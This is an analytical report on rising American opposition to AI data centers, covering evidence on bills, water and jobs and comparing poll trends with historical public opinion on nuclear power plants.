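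Support in Politico's poll also depended on who was backing the plan. Half of adults supported a plan to build more data centers across the country. When the question described a push by President Trump to develop AI by building them, support fell from 49% to 28% among Harris voters and from 36% to 15% among undecided voters. This wording added both Trump and AI, but in a later Change Research test, mentioning AI raised opposition to a national buildout by only four points. Trump's name therefore probably accounts for most of the drop. Most Republicans also oppose local data centers, though, which a partisan reaction can't explain.

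### Bills, water and jobs in independent data

The claim that data centers raise electricity bills is true in some places and doubtful for the country as a whole. Electricity prices rose 6.7% in 2025, faster than inflation, but storms and repairs to an aging grid also pushed them up. In a report, Matthew DeCourcey of the consulting firm Charles River Associates and his coauthors found that data centers had not yet raised prices nationally, but linked them to higher prices on the PJM grid, which covers parts of the Midwest and the Mid-Atlantic.

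PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to be available when the grid needs them most. When demand grows faster than supply, the auction price rises, and customers eventually pay it through their bills. *Battleground Pennsylvania*, from the environmental group NRDC, attributes much of the recent growth in demand in PJM's region to data centers. New power lines add to the cost. NationofChange reports that the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, counted 130 transmission projects approved in 2024 in seven PJM states solely to connect private data centers.

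The effect on electricity prices can be large near clusters of data centers. Bove cites a Bloomberg analysis that found wholesale electricity costs had more than doubled in some neighborhoods with data centers. Household bills rise by a smaller percentage, because the wholesale price is only part of the bill. In most of the country, extreme weather and utilities' own investments have probably added more to bills than data centers have.

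Virginians who expect higher bills therefore have good evidence, while people in states outside the PJM grid may be worrying about an increase that hasn't happened yet. Their worry isn't irrational. Fortune (2026) reports that data centers use about 4.4% of the country's electricity, up from 1.9% in 2018, and forecasts put their share near 12% by 2028 or 2030.

Water is also mainly a local problem. Data centers consumed an estimated 17 billion gallons in 2023, or about 50 gallons per American, three times as much as in 2014. By 2030, AI could need as much water as 6 to 10 million Americans use at home. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the water use is "nationally modest but potentially locally decisive". A large campus can strain a small town's water supply, and companies plan to build most new data centers in rural areas.

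Skeptics are largely right about long-run jobs, since a data center employs many people during construction but few once it is running. In *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, a study of 2,191 projects, Miklian (2026) describes the usual local gains in jobs and taxes as slim. Miklian argues that this weakens a developer's threat to build elsewhere. The threat may frighten officials who want the investment, but it has little effect on residents who don't expect to benefit.

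Miklian also writes that residents may feel shut out because companies often choose sites and negotiate over land, infrastructure and tax breaks privately. The public may learn of a project only after much of this is settled. People who then distrust the developer are reacting to its conduct, so a better explanation of AI's benefits would not necessarily restore their trust.

### Do the 2025 findings still hold?

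Ansolabehere's estimate of support is out of date. In November 2025, about 40% of respondents supported a data center in their area and 32% opposed one, but later polls rarely found more support than opposition. In Politico's series, support fell from 37% in January 2026 to 24% in July, while opposition rose from 28% to 41%, according to BTW Media. The share taking neither side stayed at about 35%.

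Finding out whether quality of life still matters most would require asking a new sample the same five questions. But the 2025 model can be used to test whether worry about bills could have caused the shift. In November 2025, 34% of respondents did not yet expect a data center to raise electricity prices. If all of them had come to expect it, and each had become 18 points less likely to support one, overall support would have fallen by about 6 points (0.34 × 18), less than half the 13-point drop in Politico's polls over six months.

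The estimate leaves out people who went from expecting slightly higher bills to expecting much higher ones, and bills may also matter more to people now. There are signs of both. Tampa Free Press' *Lights Out?* reports that 69% of voters in Morning Consult's polling blamed AI data centers for rising household electricity prices, up 15 points since October 2025, when data centers were the least-blamed cause on the list. Bills probably explain a good part of the growth in opposition, but not all of it.

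Environmental worry rose most among Democrats and young adults, which fits the pattern of who turned against data centers. In Politico's polls, opposition rose by 20 points among Harris voters and by 7 among Trump voters between January and July. Young adults also seem to have turned against data centers, since Clark and Halsey still found younger voters more supportive in December 2025. But the 12-point rise in high environmental concern is much smaller than the 33-point rise in opposition that Heatmap recorded over a similar period. Many new opponents must have already been worried about the environment or have turned against data centers for another reason.

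People may have stopped believing in the benefits. Nearly two-thirds of Ansolabehere's respondents expected long-term jobs. In AP-NORC's July 2026 poll, only about two in ten adults thought data centers were extremely or very beneficial for job creation, and about a third saw little or no benefit. The questions differ too much to measure a decline, but jobs were by far the most common reason for supporting a data center in Gallup's April survey, named by 55% of supporters, compared with 13% who named tax revenue. If people stop expecting jobs, support will fall even if their views of the drawbacks stay the same.

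Dislike of AI is a better explanation for the level of opposition than for its growth, because Annenberg found that opposition to data centers rose while general views of AI stayed stable. The link between using AI and supporting data centers also seems to have weakened. In December 2025, Clark and Halsey found that moderate and heavy users were about 20% more supportive than other people, but by the following summer Annenberg found only a small difference.

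Distrust of the companies fits the later evidence better, because a person can like a chatbot and still expect its maker to leave the town worse off. In June 2026, Third Way held an online focus group of 100 swing voters, and Sagatelova and Becker concluded that opposition had less to do with AI than with anger at large corporations and government. Most participants were open to a data center if it brought the promised benefits, but they doubted it would. One complained that companies get huge tax breaks and then fail to deliver the jobs. A focus group this size can't represent the country, and Third Way would prefer to find that better terms could overcome the opposition.

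Miquel Vila of Data Center Watch, a project that monitors the disputes, disagrees. He told *Fortune* that people without a data center in their backyard see stopping data centers as a way to stop AI. Under both explanations, people would object to a data center owned by an AI company. If a local hospital or university owned the data center and used it for its own AI, people who distrust technology companies would probably object much less, while people who want to stop AI would probably object almost as much.

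## How the change compares with opinion on nuclear power

Gallup found that the share of Americans against a nuclear plant in their area rose from 45% in June 1976 to 73% in June 1986, a period that included two famous reactor accidents. In Heatmap's polls, the share of voters against a data center near their home rose from 42% in August 2025 to 75% in August 2026. This rise began and ended at almost the same levels as the nuclear one, but it took one year instead of ten and happened without a comparable disaster.

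Researchers often compare AI with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this work, lists several differences, including the speed of AI progress, the leading role of private companies and AI being software. The last difference matters less because AI runs in data centers, which, like reactors, are large buildings that some people have to live near.

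### Three Mile Island and the years after it

Organized opposition to nuclear power appeared in the 1960s, when environmentalists worried about what heat from the plants did to streams, according to IEEE Spectrum. Most Americans still favored the technology. By the mid-1970s the pollster Harris was asking whether people favored or opposed building more nuclear plants, and ABC News and *The Washington Post* later continued the series. ABC News/Washington Post's *Opposition to Nuclear Power Spikes* (2011) lists the results, including these:

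| Date | Favor | Oppose | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1976 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| April 5, 1979 | 52% | 42% | 6% |
| April 15, 1979 | 44% | 43% | 13% |
| May 1979 | 52% | 42% | 6% |
| November 1980 | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| April 1983 | 27% | 65% | 8% |
| April 30, 1986 | 28% | 68% | 4% |
| May 19, 1986 | 19% | 78% | 3% |
| March 1990 | 22% | 76% | 2% |
| June 2005 | 34% | 64% | 2% |
| July 2008 | 44% | 53% | 3% |
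| April 2011 | 33% | 64% | 3% |

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It leaked a little radiation and killed nobody. Resources for the Future, a research organization, reviewed more than 40 polls from the following ten months. Before the accident, roughly 60% of Americans favored building more plants and 30% opposed it, and net support was +26. By mid-April, net support had fallen to +1. It rose to +19 in August, but opponents briefly outnumbered supporters in the fall, around the time a presidential commission reported on the accident. In January 1980, net support was +12, about half its level before the accident.

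During the first half of April 1979, support for nuclear power fell by eight points while opposition rose by only one. The net shift was therefore mostly from support to being unsure, and support had recovered by late May.

The accident hardly changed what people thought about safety. A week after it, 30% told Harris that nuclear plants were "not so safe", two points more than in October 1978. Resources for the Future gives two reasons for the mild reaction. First, the accident confirmed what people already believed, since supporters could point out that the emergency systems had worked and opponents that only luck had prevented a catastrophe. Second, opinion had begun to turn against nuclear power before the accident. In October 1978, Harris found 56% against a nuclear plant in their own community and 35% in favor, a sharp reversal from earlier years. CBS News and *The New York Times* repeated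 the question shortly after the accident and found almost no change.

After Three Mile Island, opposition to nuclear power grew most between November 1980 and April 1983, rising from 47% to 65% without another major accident. Harris worked on the 1979 and 1980 polls but not the later ones, so the change of pollster may account for some of the 18-point rise. Opposition was still about two-thirds in 1985, which suggests that most of the rise was real.

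The sociologist Eugene Rosa, who reviewed three decades of nuclear polls with Riley Dunlap in 1994, writes in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* that Three Mile Island left the public ambivalent and that the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, turned that ambivalence into opposition. On the question about building more plants, though, a large majority was already opposed three years before Chernobyl. The explosion raised opposition by about ten points in May 1986, and opposition was nearly as high four years later.

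### Gallup's series since 1994

Gallup asks whether people favor or oppose using nuclear energy as "one of the ways" to supply the country's electricity. Its published results run from 1994 to 2025.

| Year | Favor | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 57% | 37% |
| 2001 | 46% | 48% |
| 2004 | 56% | 39% |
| 2010 | 62% | 33% |
| 2011 | 57% | 38% |
| 2012 | 57% | 40% |
| 2015 | 51% | 43% |
| 2016 | 44% | 54% |
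| 2019 | 49% | 49% |
| 2023 | 55% | 44% |
| 2025 | 61% | 35% |

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Gallup had finished a survey a few days earlier and found the same level of support for nuclear power a year later. ABC News/Washington Post polled five weeks after the accident and described an 11-point "spike" in opposition to new plants since 2008, but opposition had been just as high in June 2005. Strong opposition did reach a new high of 47%, up from 37% in 2005 and 23% in 2008.

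The only majority against nuclear energy in Gallup's series came in 2016, five years after Fukushima. Riffkin's *For First Time, Majority in U.S. Oppose Nuclear Energy* (2016) attributes it to cheap energy, which made nuclear power seem less necessary. Gallup's *Americans' Support for Nuclear Energy Highest in a Decade* (2023) similarly argues that support tends to rise and fall with the price of oil across the series.

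Gallup's figures support this only weakly. In 15 of the years since 2001, Gallup also asked how much people worried about the availability and affordability of energy. The correlation between the share who worried a great deal and the share who favored nuclear energy is about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Both shares were low in 2016, which fits Riffkin's explanation. But the share who worried a great deal was lower in 2025 than in 2001 (35% versus 46%), while support for nuclear energy was higher (61% versus 46%). Something else must have driven much of the recent rise. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* points to a growing openness to nuclear power as a low-emission source, and notes that technology companies had pledged to expand it to power their data centers.

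### Nuclear polls also disagree with one another

*2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) reported in May 2026 that 77% of Americans favored nuclear energy and 23% opposed it. Bisconti's firm has long polled for the nuclear industry. Its question has no neutral option, and the survey counted nobody as undecided. Gallup's latest figures, from 2025, were 61% in favor and 35% opposed.

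The gap between Bisconti and Gallup persists when both surveys are from the same year. *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2025) found 72% in favor, 11 points more than Gallup. Leaving out the 4% with no opinion raises Gallup's figure to 64%, which narrows the gap to about eight points. The lack of a neutral answer can't explain the gap, because neither survey offers one and their wording is almost identical. The sample is a likely cause, since Bisconti uses an opt-in panel and Gallup telephones people at random. The earlier questions in each survey may matter too. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, made a similar complaint in 2015, noting that Gallup and the industry's trade association got very different numbers from the same basic question.

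Question wording has large effects in polls on nuclear power. In 2005, 54% of Gallup's respondents favored using nuclear energy, but three months later only 34% of ABC and *Post* respondents favored building more plants. Someone can accept existing reactors without wanting new ones. When Gallup offered a middle option in March 2026, asking whether the country should put more, less or about the same emphasis on nuclear energy, 46% chose more (*Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear*, 2026). After Three Mile Island, between 67% and 75% approved of a temporary moratorium until safety questions were answered, yet only 21% to 26% would have objected to new licenses under better safety standards. Resources for the Future calculated that such assurances could shift opposition by 40 points.

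In May 1986, 19% of Americans favored new nuclear plants. Rosa reports that a March 1999 poll about building more plants still found 26% in favor and 60% opposed. Comparing the 1986 figure with the 57% who favored nuclear energy in 1994 makes opinion look as if it recovered within eight years, but the 1994 figure doesn't measure support for new plants.

### A nuclear plant or a data center next door

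The best comparison of opinion on nuclear plants and AI data centers comes from a March 2026 survey in which Gallup asked the same 1,000 adults about having each in their area. Gallup used parallel wording for the two questions and varied which came first. Of those adults, 53% opposed the nuclear plant and 71% opposed the data center.

Fortune wrote that opposition to local data centers "blew past" the highest opposition Gallup had recorded to a local nuclear plant, which was 63%. That is the record only for Gallup's current question, which dates from 2001. An older Gallup question, which simply asked whether people would be against a plant within five miles, found 73% opposed in June 1986, two months after Chernobyl. Local opposition to data centers was about as high in early 2026.

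Gallup's detailed results show that the gap between the two facilities comes mainly from men and from younger adults.

| Group | Oppose a nuclear plant | Oppose an AI data center | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 38% | 68% | 30 |
| Women | 67% | 76% | 9 |
| Aged 18–34 | 47% | 74% | 27 |
| Aged 55 and over | 59% | 69% | 10 |
| Republicans | 43% | 63% | 20 |
| Independents | 54% | 74% | 20 |
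| Democrats | 57% | 75% | 18 |

Men account for about three-quarters of the national gap. Most men would accept a reactor but not a data center, while women were nearly as opposed to a reactor as to a data center. The questions also gave different purposes for the two facilities, saying that the nuclear plant would "provide electricity for the U.S.", which most people want, and that the data center would support AI technology, which many people don't want.

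In the 2011 ABC and *Post* poll, 67% opposed a nuclear plant within 50 miles of their home, and nearly as many, 64%, opposed new plants anywhere in the country. By contrast, Change Research found that opposition to building data centers locally was 12 points higher than opposition to building them nationally.

Matching questions about the two technologies in general are harder to find. Gallup's nuclear question is about a policy, while the main AI questions are about good and harm. Quinnipiac's question about daily life is the closest in form, because it also has no middle option. In March 2026, 34% expected AI to do more good and 55% more harm, a net of −21. Nuclear energy's lowest net support in Gallup's series was −10, in 2016, but net support for new nuclear plants fell to −59 in May 1986. AI was less popular than nuclear energy has ever been in Gallup's series, but far less unpopular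 than new reactors became after Chernobyl. This ranking is rough, because favoring nuclear energy as "one of the ways" to make electricity commits a person to very little, so Gallup's question probably overstates support.

### How fast opinion moved

The table shows the average speed of each change, always in the share giving the negative answer.

| Question | Period | Negative answers | Points per month |
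|---|---|---|---|
| **Local facilities** | | | |
| Nuclear plant in the area (Gallup) | June 1976 – April 1979 | 45% to 60% | 0.4 |
| Nuclear plant in the area (Gallup) | April 1979 – June 1986 | 60% to 73% | 0.2 |
| Data center nearby (Heatmap) | August 2025 – August 2026 | 42% to 75% | 2.8 |
| Data center in the area (Annenberg) | Early spring – summer 2026 | 49% to 61% | 3.0 |
| **The technology in general** | | | |
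| More nuclear plants (Harris) | July 1976 – April 1979 | 22% to 43% | 0.6 |
| More nuclear plants (ABC News) | November 1980 – April 1983 | 47% to 65% | 0.6 |
| More nuclear plants (ABC News) | April 30 – May 19, 1986 | 68% to 78% | 16 |
| Use of nuclear energy (Gallup) | March 2015 – March 2016 | 43% to 54% | 0.9 |
| AI: more concerned than excited (Pew) | December 2022 – August 2023 | 38% to 52% | 1.8 |
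| AI: more harm than good (Gallup–Bentley) | 2025 – May 2026 | 31% to 39% | 0.7 |
| AI: more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | April 2025 – March 2026 | 44% to 55% | 1.0 |

On these averages, local opposition to data centers grew about six times as fast as local opposition to nuclear plants did in the late 1970s. The true difference may be smaller, because Gallup's first two nuclear polls were nearly three years apart. If most of the 15-point rise came in the months before October 1978, when Harris first found local majorities opposed, nuclear opposition may have grown almost as fast for a while. The gap between polls does not affect the totals, though. Heatmap recorded a larger rise in one year (33 points) than Gallup did over the decade that included both accidents (28 points).

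The monthly rate for the Chernobyl change, by contrast, is misleadingly high. Opposition rose by ten points in 19 days and then stopped rising, so the pace of 16 points per month did not last a full month. After a sudden shock, the longer pollsters wait to measure opinion again, the lower the calculated rate.

General opinion of AI has not moved unusually fast compared with opinion on nuclear power. In 2025–26 it worsened by 0.7 to 1.0 points per month on the harm questions. Opinion of nuclear energy worsened at about the same pace in 2015–16, when the issue drew very little attention. The 2023 jump in Pew's surveys was faster but lasted less than eight months. Only opposition to data centers has outpaced the nuclear record for as long as a year.

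### Accidents and slower causes

American opinion turned against nuclear power mostly without accidents, though the change is popularly attributed to one. The rise in opposition to data centers is similar in this respect, since nothing like Three Mile Island set it off. The public had turned against local nuclear plants by October 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and it turned against new construction in the quiet years after 1980. In a later poll described in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, 42% said the 1979 accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and just as many said it had not affected their opinion.

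The accident at Three Mile Island got people's attention. It happened twelve days after the release of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown that a power company tries to hide. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) argue that a hazard's impact depends on psychological, social and cultural responses as well as on the damage it does, which is why risks that experts consider minor can alarm the public and have large effects on society and the economy. Disputes over data centers could spread concern in a similar way, with each town's fight reported in the next, but nobody has tested this.

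Distrust of the companies is a closer parallel. In 1979, majorities consistently accused Metropolitan Edison, which ran the plant, of hiding the danger from the public. *Nuclear reactions*, a review of nuclear opinion, reports that trust in the industry fell to a record low after the accident. Residents have a similar complaint when they learn of a data center only after the company has settled terms with local officials, though their complaint is about money and land instead of radiation.

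### Dread and unfamiliarity

The best-known theory of why people fear nuclear power comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic, who set out the approach in *Perception of risk* (1987). Slovic and others asked people to rate hazards on characteristics such as whether the risk is voluntary, how familiar it is and whether it could kill many people at once. As *Mapping acceptance* (2024) explains, statistical analysis of such ratings produced two underlying factors. Dread risk covers hazards that seem catastrophic, deadly and out of control, while unknown risk covers those that seem new, invisible or slow to show their effects. In an early study of 30 activities and technologies, participants rated nuclear power at or near the worst end of the scale on almost every characteristic.

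Contrary to this theory, Gallup found that people object more to a data center nearby than to a nuclear plant. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) reports that 44% of those against more nuclear plants mentioned safety, including the risk of catastrophe. Opponents of data centers, by contrast, mostly mention water, energy, noise and bills, which are ordinary concerns that most people understand.

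Men and women differ less over data centers than over nuclear plants, which also suggests that dread matters less for data centers. In Gallup's 2026 survey, opposition to a nuclear plant was 29 points higher among women than among men, while the difference for data centers was eight points. *Nuclear reactions* found decades earlier that demographic factors had little influence on nuclear attitudes, with gender the main exception. If the same fears caused opposition to both kinds of facility, the differences should be more alike.

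AI fits Slovic's description much better than data centers do. Many people consider it new, hard to control and possibly catastrophic, and people who dread AI could come to dread the buildings that run it. That would explain the University of Virginia's finding that a data center draws more opposition than a warehouse. This explanation fits less well with Annenberg's finding that people who often use AI oppose local data centers almost as much as people who don't use it.

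People also judge more than risk. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) notes that researchers have found, for many technologies, that people who consider a technology useful also tend to consider it safe. A data center may therefore lose support only because residents see no use for it, even if it seems no more dangerous than before.

### Who gains and who pays

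Nuclear plants and data centers both create construction jobs and tax revenue, but only nuclear plants supply something their neighbors were already buying. Those neighbors are asked to accept a small chance of disaster in return for electricity, while people near a data center are asked to share their electricity and water so that people elsewhere can use AI.

In Bisconti's 2026 survey, 44% of people who considered energy a very serious problem strongly favored nuclear power, compared with 20% of everyone else. Gallup, however, found slightly more opposition to data centers among people who worry about energy than among those who don't. Rising electricity prices could therefore help the nuclear industry and hurt data centers, even though technology companies have shown interest in reviving closed nuclear plants, including the one at Three Mile Island, to power their data centers.

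The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power, argues that perceived benefits predict support better than perceived risks do. Its *Nuclear Cognition* also finds that long-term swings in opinion followed people's sense of energy scarcity more than their fear of accidents. The 2011 ABC and *Post* poll gives reason for caution, because support was clearly linked to perceived safety. Among people who thought nuclear plants very safe, 84% favored building more, compared with 33% of those who thought them only somewhat safe. However, people who liked nuclear power for other reasons may also have been readier to call it safe.

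If benefits matter most, data center developers are in a weaker position than the nuclear industry was in 1979, because few people say their own town needs a data center. According to Resources for the Future, nuclear power kept plurality support after the Three Mile Island accident because many people believed the country needed it and thought engineers could make it safe.

### Party divisions

Republicans have favored nuclear energy more than Democrats have throughout Gallup's series. In 2025, 74% of Republicans, 64% of independents and 46% of Democrats favored it. Still, support fell in both parties between 2015 and 2016, by 15 points among Republicans and eight among Democrats, Riffkin reports. Pew Research Center found that support for more plants rose in both parties between 2020 and 2025, by 16 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats. Over the shorter period from 2023 to 2025,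 Gallup found a rise among Republicans and independents but not among Democrats.

Local data centers divide the parties about as much as local nuclear plants do. In the March 2026 survey, Democrats were 12 points more likely than Republicans to oppose a data center and 14 points more likely to oppose a nuclear plant. But majorities of both parties opposed a data center, while most Republicans would accept a nuclear plant.

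The history of nuclear power suggests that the gap could widen. The Breakthrough Institute argues that politicians and other elites split over nuclear power first, according to their worldviews, and the public followed. By 2026, elites had not yet split entirely along party lines over AI. The president was promoting data centers and Democratic candidates were campaigning against them, but Texas's Republican governor had paused data center permits.

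### Whether opinion recovers

Support for building nuclear plants took almost half a century to return to its earlier level. Harris found 61% in favor in 1976, and Pew found 59% in 2025 on a similar question. Most of the recent rise came after 2020, when support was 43%. Local opposition fell more slowly, from 73% in 1986 to 63% in 2001 and 53% in 2026, though the first drop is uncertain because the older question was worded differently. On the newer question, opposition was already 55% in 2006, so it may not have really changed in the past 20 years.

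Support sometimes recovered quickly, but the recovery did not always last. Net support for new nuclear plants had regained 18 points by August 1979, a few months after the Three Mile Island accident, but it lost them again by the fall.

The eventual recovery doesn't show that people get used to construction either. In its last decade, only three new reactors joined the American fleet and eight shut down, so very few people had to accept a new one nearby. In a 2022 Bisconti survey, 86% of people who already lived near a reactor would have accepted a small modular reactor, a new and more compact design, at the nearest existing plant, compared with 70% of the general public in 2026. But some of these neighbors work at the plant or chose to move there, and agreeing to expand a familiar site is easier than accepting a new one.

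The age pattern in opposition also differs between nuclear plants and data centers. Adults aged 18 to 34 are 12 points less opposed to a local nuclear plant than people aged 55 and over, so opposition should ease a little as younger generations replace older ones. Younger adults are slightly more opposed to data centers than older adults are, so generational change should not reduce that opposition.

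### Did the public stop nuclear construction?

Construction of American nuclear reactors continued after the 1979 accident, but orders for new ones had already dried up, with the last for many years placed in 1978. Of the 94 reactors now running, 44 began operating in the 1980s, according to Pew Research Center, and the number of operating reactors peaked in 1990. Gallup (2019) gives a different account, writing that the accident "effectively halted" the growth of nuclear power and that no new plants were built for 30 years.

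By then, orders had already collapsed for economic reasons. Growth in electricity demand had slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, while construction costs and interest rates had climbed, so utilities had less need for large plants and more trouble paying for them. National opinion can't have caused the collapse, because it turned against new plants only after utilities had stopped ordering them. In October 1978, supporters of building more plants still outnumbered opponents by two to one.

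The public may still have helped keep orders from resuming. Cohen and Lichter argued in *Nuclear Power* in the early 1980s that activists, concerned citizens and the mass media had taken over decisions that once belonged to professionals and policymakers. They counted this among the main reasons for the lack of new orders and the many cancellations after 1979. Public opinion could also have led to stricter regulation. The share telling Gallup that nuclear operations should be cut back until there were stricter rules rose from 40% in 1976 to 66% after Three Mile Island. Stricter rules raise the cost of a plant, which makes it hard to separate the effect of public opinion from that of economics.

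Public opinion does not appear to have been the main obstacle to building nuclear plants, since construction did not revive when support did. Support for nuclear energy reached 62% in 2010, and utilities had begun planning new plants. Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* says that Fukushima stopped most of those plans, even though Americans continued to consider nuclear plants safe until 2014. Cheap natural gas made new reactors a poor investment at about the same time.

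Data centers will be a clearer test of how much public opposition matters than nuclear power was. Utilities had economic reasons to stop ordering reactors, whereas technology companies wanted to build data centers faster than ever when public opinion turned against them. If construction slows in the places that have restricted data centers and continues elsewhere, falling demand will not be a plausible explanation.
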